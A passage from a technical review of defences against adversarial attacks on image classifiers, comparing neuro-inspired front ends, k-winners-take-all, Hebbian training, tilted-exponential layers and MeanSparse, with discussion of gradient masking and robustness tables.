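*LCANets++* (2023) reports results on an audio task. At a budget of 0.01, PGD reduced a plain CNN's accuracy from 86.6% to 38.2%, and that of a network with one competitive layer from 93.9% to 2.8%. A version with several such layers kept 58.8%, but this figure is doubtful because PGD was probably failing against that network. At a budget of 0.03, PGD left its accuracy at 56.7%, while single-step FGSM reduced it to 41.4%.

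For images, *LCANets* reports that the front end made adversarially trained networks more robust, which suggests using it with adversarial training rather than instead of it.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Robustness to ordinary corruptions follows a different pattern. Piper and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity:

| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Average |
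|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| EVNet | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 41.9% |

The front ends improve the average by only 2 to 3 points, and they make weather effects such as fog and snow harder to handle. PRIME, which trains a network on randomly altered images, raised an ordinary ResNet50 to 52.6%. Adding EVNet's front end to PRIME raised that only to 53.2%, but it raised average accuracy over the twelve attacks from 14.3% to 30.7%.

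Adversarial training reduces accuracy on corrupted images, to 32.3% in Dapello and colleagues' tests. VOneNet therefore outperforms it by 3 points in their main comparison, which averages attacks and corruptions, despite being slightly less accurate under attack. EVNet's lead over adversarial training in Piper and colleagues' overall score likewise comes entirely from corruptions. The adversarially trained network is more accurate under attack and on images in a changed style, such as sketches and cartoons, where it scores 39.5% and EVNet scores 38.1%.

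The measured V1 distributions may matter more for corruptions than for attacks. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, drawing the filter settings uniformly instead of from those distributions caused a relative drop of 8.7% in robustness to corruptions.

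## Sparse activations inside the network

A front end acts on a perturbation only once, before the first layer. Any error it lets through, such as a wrongly switched entry in a sparse code, enters an ordinary network, where active ReLUs pass changes on in full and later layers can amplify them. Suppose a front end cuts a perturbation to a third of its size relative to the image. The perturbation ends up 2.5 times its original relative size if each of the next five layers increases it by half, but only 11% of that size if each layer shrinks it by a fifth. This is a reason to repeat the front end's operations in later layers, so that units compete there too and only the strongest responses remain.

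### Keeping the k largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with a function called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA). It keeps the k largest of a layer's N outputs and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

The designer chooses one sparsity ratio γ for the whole network, and k is γN rounded down. A convolutional layer selects the k outputs it keeps from all channels and positions together. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 65,536 outputs keeps 6,553 of them.

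A k-WTA layer's output can jump when its input changes slightly, whereas a ReLU's output changes gradually. Suppose k is 1, the two largest outputs are 1.00 and 0.99, and a unit in the next layer weights them by 2 and −3. That unit receives 2.00. If the first output falls by 0.02, the layer keeps the second instead, and the unit receives −2.97. With ReLUs, the same fall would change the unit's input by only 0.04. A smaller γ makes the jumps larger because the outputs near the cutoff are larger.

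Xiao and colleagues prove that such jumps are densely packed around every image. Their theorem concerns one layer with m inputs, l outputs, random Gaussian weights and no biases. Multiplying an image by a constant never changes the winners, so the theorem considers only d, the part of a change that is perpendicular to the image x. If

l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ the set of winners changes for every perturbation with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β.

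The required width is very large. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5, changing every value by 8/255 corresponds to β ≈ 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the right side is then about 120 million times C, so the theorem probably doesn't cover layers of practical size. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the network's answer stays correct when the winners change.

Xiao and colleagues created that second gap deliberately, to mask gradients. They wanted a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated". They expected BPDA to fail because the attacker would need a smooth substitute in every layer, and the errors from these substitutes would accumulate. They argue that training still works because different training images activate almost separate sets of units in a wide layer, so each weight update changes few of the sets of winning units.

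### An attack that looks across the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, where the original evaluation had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the difference between the true class's logit and the next highest one along a random direction. This difference stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient was accurate on each level but could not be used to predict the next one.

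When the loss changes in steps like a staircase, the slope at a single point doesn't show which way the loss rises overall, but comparing points several steps apart does. At each of 100 attack steps, Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope of the loss around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and γ = 0.1.

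| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not run |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not run |
| Adversarial (PGD) | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The last row is the most damaging for k-WTA. Adversarial training with ReLUs gave over 40% accuracy, but adding k-WTA removed nearly all of it. PGD can't reliably find harmful perturbations through k-WTA layers, so the network learned to resist only weak ones, just as the thermometer-encoded network did.

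Xiao and colleagues tested for gradient masking by transferring perturbations from other networks, including an independently trained copy of the k-WTA network. These perturbations did less damage than white-box attacks, which they took as a sign that gradients weren't masked. Tramèr and colleagues reply that perturbations often transfer badly because separately trained networks can differ greatly internally. In their experience, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 13% or 50% accuracy.

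The patch code of Bakiskan and colleagues also jumps when a coefficient drops out of the top T, so estimating the average slope over a wide neighbourhood would be a natural way to attack that front end too.

### Hebbian and anti-Hebbian training

The Santa Barbara group changed both how the inner layers process an image and how they learn. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, modified the first six convolutional blocks of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Hebbian learning, an idea from neuroscience, strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together, while anti-Hebbian learning weakens connections. The group applied Hebbian learning to the filters that respond most strongly to an input and anti-Hebbian learning to all the others.

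At each position in the image, they sort the N filters' responses from the largest, y⁽¹⁾, to the smallest, y⁽ᴺ⁾, and compute

L_block = (y⁽¹⁾ + … + y⁽ᴷ⁾)/K − λ(y⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾ + … + y⁽ᴺ⁾)/(N − K).

They average this over all positions and images. Training minimizes the usual classification loss minus λ times L_block for each of the six blocks, with λ set to 0.1 and K to a tenth of the number of filters. Each response is divided by the l2 norm of its filter's weights, so larger weights alone don't raise L_block. The weights have to align more closely with the inputs they already match well.

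Two further steps make the activations sparser, both in training and in use:

- **Divisive normalization** divides each response by 0.1 · M_max + 0.9 · M, where M is the average response at that position and M_max is the highest such average in the image. Strong responses then suppress weak ones at the same position. The M_max term keeps the division from magnifying faint patches. If M_max is 1 and M is 0.05, the divisor is 0.145 instead of 0.05.
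- **Thresholding** keeps the largest 20% of each filter's outputs across the image and sets the rest to zero.

To see whether the blocks suppress noise, Cekic and colleagues compared the input to each block for a clean image with the input for the same image plus Gaussian noise. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the clean input divided by the squared length of the difference. The ratio was well above the ordinary network's, especially in the six modified blocks. This is the right kind of measurement for testing whether later layers attenuate what earlier ones let through, but they report it only for random noise, not for adversarial perturbations.

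The ablations show that the distinction matters. All these networks were trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack budgets are 0.25 for l2 and 2/255 for l-infinity, which is a quarter of the usual l-infinity budget.

| Network | Clean | Noise | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
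| Complete method | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Without the Hebbian loss | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Batch normalization instead of divisive | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Without thresholding | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Every variant handles noise better than the ordinary network, but the variants without the Hebbian loss or without thresholding are easier to attack than the ordinary network. A layer can suppress random changes and still pass on, or even amplify, the changes an attacker chooses.

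Thresholding makes the largest difference under attack, but it is also the step most likely to mask gradients. Keeping the top 20% of one filter's outputs is k-WTA applied to a single channel. Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did no additional damage, and concluded that the robustness did not come from masking. This check is useful, but they do not report an attack designed for the jumps that thresholding creates, like the one that defeated k-WTA, so the 21.5% could be too high.

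### The tilted-exponential layer

Puranik, Beirami and colleagues later replaced the sorting with a smooth calculation borrowed from radio communication, in *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer* (2023). A radio receiver compares a noisy signal with every message the sender might have transmitted and calculates how probable each one is. Puranik and colleagues likewise treat an image patch as one of M templates plus Gaussian noise. The templates are the layer's filters, which the network has to learn.

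Let yᵢ be the response of filter i to a patch, again divided by the filter's length. Finding the templates that make the training patches most probable amounts to maximizing

L_TEXP = (1/t) · log[ (exp(ty₁) + … + exp(ty_M))/M ],

averaged over all patches. The tilt t is the inverse of the assumed noise variance. A small t makes the expression close to the mean response, and a large t makes it close to the largest one. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss minus 0.001 times L_TEXP.

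The gradient turns each filter towards the patch in proportion to the filter's softmax weight, which is exp(tyᵢ) divided by the sum of all M such terms. At the training tilt of t = 1.92, two filters that respond with 2 and 1 get weights of 87% and 13%. The stronger filter therefore turns most, without the responses having to be sorted.

In use, the layer outputs the softmax weights, computed with a much smaller tilt of 0.192 to allow for more noise than the training images contain. It then sets a filter's output to zero wherever that output is below the filter's average over the image plus half a standard deviation. These steps replace the ReLU and batch normalization.

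Puranik and colleagues argue that the softmax reduces sensitivity because it flattens when one response is much larger than another, whereas a perturbation can still add to a ReLU's output. At the tilt they chose, the flattening is slight. With two filters, the slope falls by half only when the responses differ by about 9, but their scaling argument implies that a patch typically has a norm of about 5, and no response can exceed the patch's norm. The softmax may help more by making each output depend on how a filter's response compares with the others, so that changes common to all filters cancel.

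They changed only the first layer of VGG-16 and tested the network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. For the adversarially trained networks, they used l-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255 in training.

| Network | Clean | Noise | l-infinity, 2/255 | l2, 0.25 | l1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.3% | 24.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Hebbian blocks | 87.7% | 62.8% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
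| Tilted-exponential layer | 88.3% | 75.1% | 41.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial training | 88.0% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 51.3% |

One tilted-exponential layer does much better than six Hebbian blocks. The two methods also differ in their loss and normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but it doesn't suggest that a defence needs to extend deeper into the network. The layer comes within four points of adversarial training on noise but trails it by 31 points on l-infinity attacks, even at this small budget. Adversarial training takes far more computation.

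Adding the components one at a time raised accuracy under the l-infinity attack from 10.2% to 16.1% with thresholding, to 24.5% with the softmax, and to 42.0% with the new training objective. The objective does not add a jump or a flat region to the layer, so masking is less likely to explain its 17.5-point gain than a gain from thresholding. Puranik and colleagues also tried a version in which all filters and positions competed together and only 20% of outputs were kept. Its accuracy under this attack was lower, at 27.6%, so stronger competition isn't necessarily better.

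They describe these perturbations as mild and leave strong attacks to future work. Their ImageNet tests cover only noise and other corruptions. The layer raised accuracy on noisy ImageNet images from 55.6% to 62.6% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 75.5% to 72.0%.

### Removing small deviations from the mean

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already undergone adversarial training. They freeze its weights and insert an operator before each activation function:

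a_out = μ if |a_in − μ| ≤ ασ, and a_out = a_in otherwise.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations over the training set, and α is the same for every channel. Measuring μ and σ takes one pass through the training images, which took under two minutes on CIFAR-10. Amini and colleagues then choose α, usually about 0.2 or 0.25, to give the most robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

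They reason that values close to the mean are common and therefore carry little information. Ignoring small differences among these values does little harm to the network's performance and prevents an attacker from using those differences. If a channel's activations followed a Gaussian distribution, α = 0.2 would set 16% of them to the mean.

Like the cutoff rule that led to the polarizing front end, the operator leaves changes to large values intact and can enlarge a change that crosses the cutoff. The benefit must therefore come from the many activations that stay near the mean.

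Applied to the strongest models on the RobustBench leaderboard, the operator had these effects:

| Data and norm | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.68%, 93.63% | 73.71%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 95.54%, 95.49% | 84.97%, 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 75.22%, 75.17% | 42.67%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 78.92%, 78.86% | 59.56%, 62.12% |

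The gains are small but consistent. Amini and colleagues found that inserting the operator before a single activation function helped most in the early layers, but inserting it throughout the network worked better.

Some of the gain could be gradient masking, since the operator's slope is zero near the mean. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. Accuracy under Square, which doesn't use gradients, was 57.4% without the operator and 60.3% with it at α = 0.2. Accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks was 49.1% without it and 50.4% with it. Hiding gradients alone should not make Square less effective, so the Square result is evidence of some real benefit.

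The second test was an adaptive attack that maximizes the loss minus a penalty on any change to the activations that the operator would suppress, which steers the perturbation into activations that the operator would keep. It lowered accuracy from 53.9% under ordinary 50-step PGD to 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for the network without the operator. But AutoAttack's gradient attacks, which are not adapted to the operator, had already lowered it to 50.4%, so the adaptive attack was too weak to settle the question.

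Two simple attacks would be more informative. The attacker could treat the operator's slope as 1, as in BPDA, or transfer perturbations computed on the same network without the operator. Transferred perturbations exposed the masking in Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles. *MeanSparse* lists neither attack among its ablations, and a drop in accuracy of only a point or two would cancel the CIFAR-10 gain.

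### Sparsity with and without adversarial training

Amini and colleagues also inserted the operator into an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, which tests whether it can replace adversarial training:

| Operator | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| α = 0.2 | 52.1% | 7.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| α = 0.35 | 56.4% | 14.5% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

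The operator helps at the smallest perturbation budgets but has no effect at the usual one, probably because an ordinarily trained network amplifies perturbations until they exceed the cutoff. Adversarial training keeps them smaller, so the operator removes more of them.

On this evidence, sparsity can't replace adversarial training. The ordinarily trained k-WTA network had zero accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The two Santa Barbara methods have shown robustness only at a quarter of that budget, and only against attacks that weren't designed for them.

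Adding sparsity to adversarial training has had mixed results. When Puranik and colleagues adversarially trained a network with a tilted-exponential layer, its accuracy was 66.8% under l-infinity attack, six points lower than without the layer, and 64.5% under l1 attack, 13 points higher. The layer therefore made the network less specialized in the kind of attack it had trained on. It also raised accuracy on noisy images from 78.8% to 81.1%.

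The timing of each addition may explain why MeanSparse improved l-infinity robustness while the other two reduced it. Amini and colleagues add the MeanSparse operator after training, so the training attack has accurate gradients. The k-WTA and tilted-exponential layers were in place during adversarial training, which clearly weakened the training attack for k-WTA. The same may have happened with the tilted-exponential layer, but that layer also discards information and slightly lowers clean accuracy, which could instead explain its lower robustness.

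The evidence thus favours sparsity as a modest addition to a network that is already robust. Amini and colleagues reached 75.28% with a WideResNet-94-16, compared with 73.71% from adversarial training alone. They reported this as the highest l-infinity accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench at the time, though later entries may have passed it. The Santa Barbara group's sparse-code front end reached 37.33% at the same budget, against an attack that had not converged. Much of the difference comes from network size, because the front end used a far smaller ResNet-32, for which adversarial training gives only 42 to 46%.
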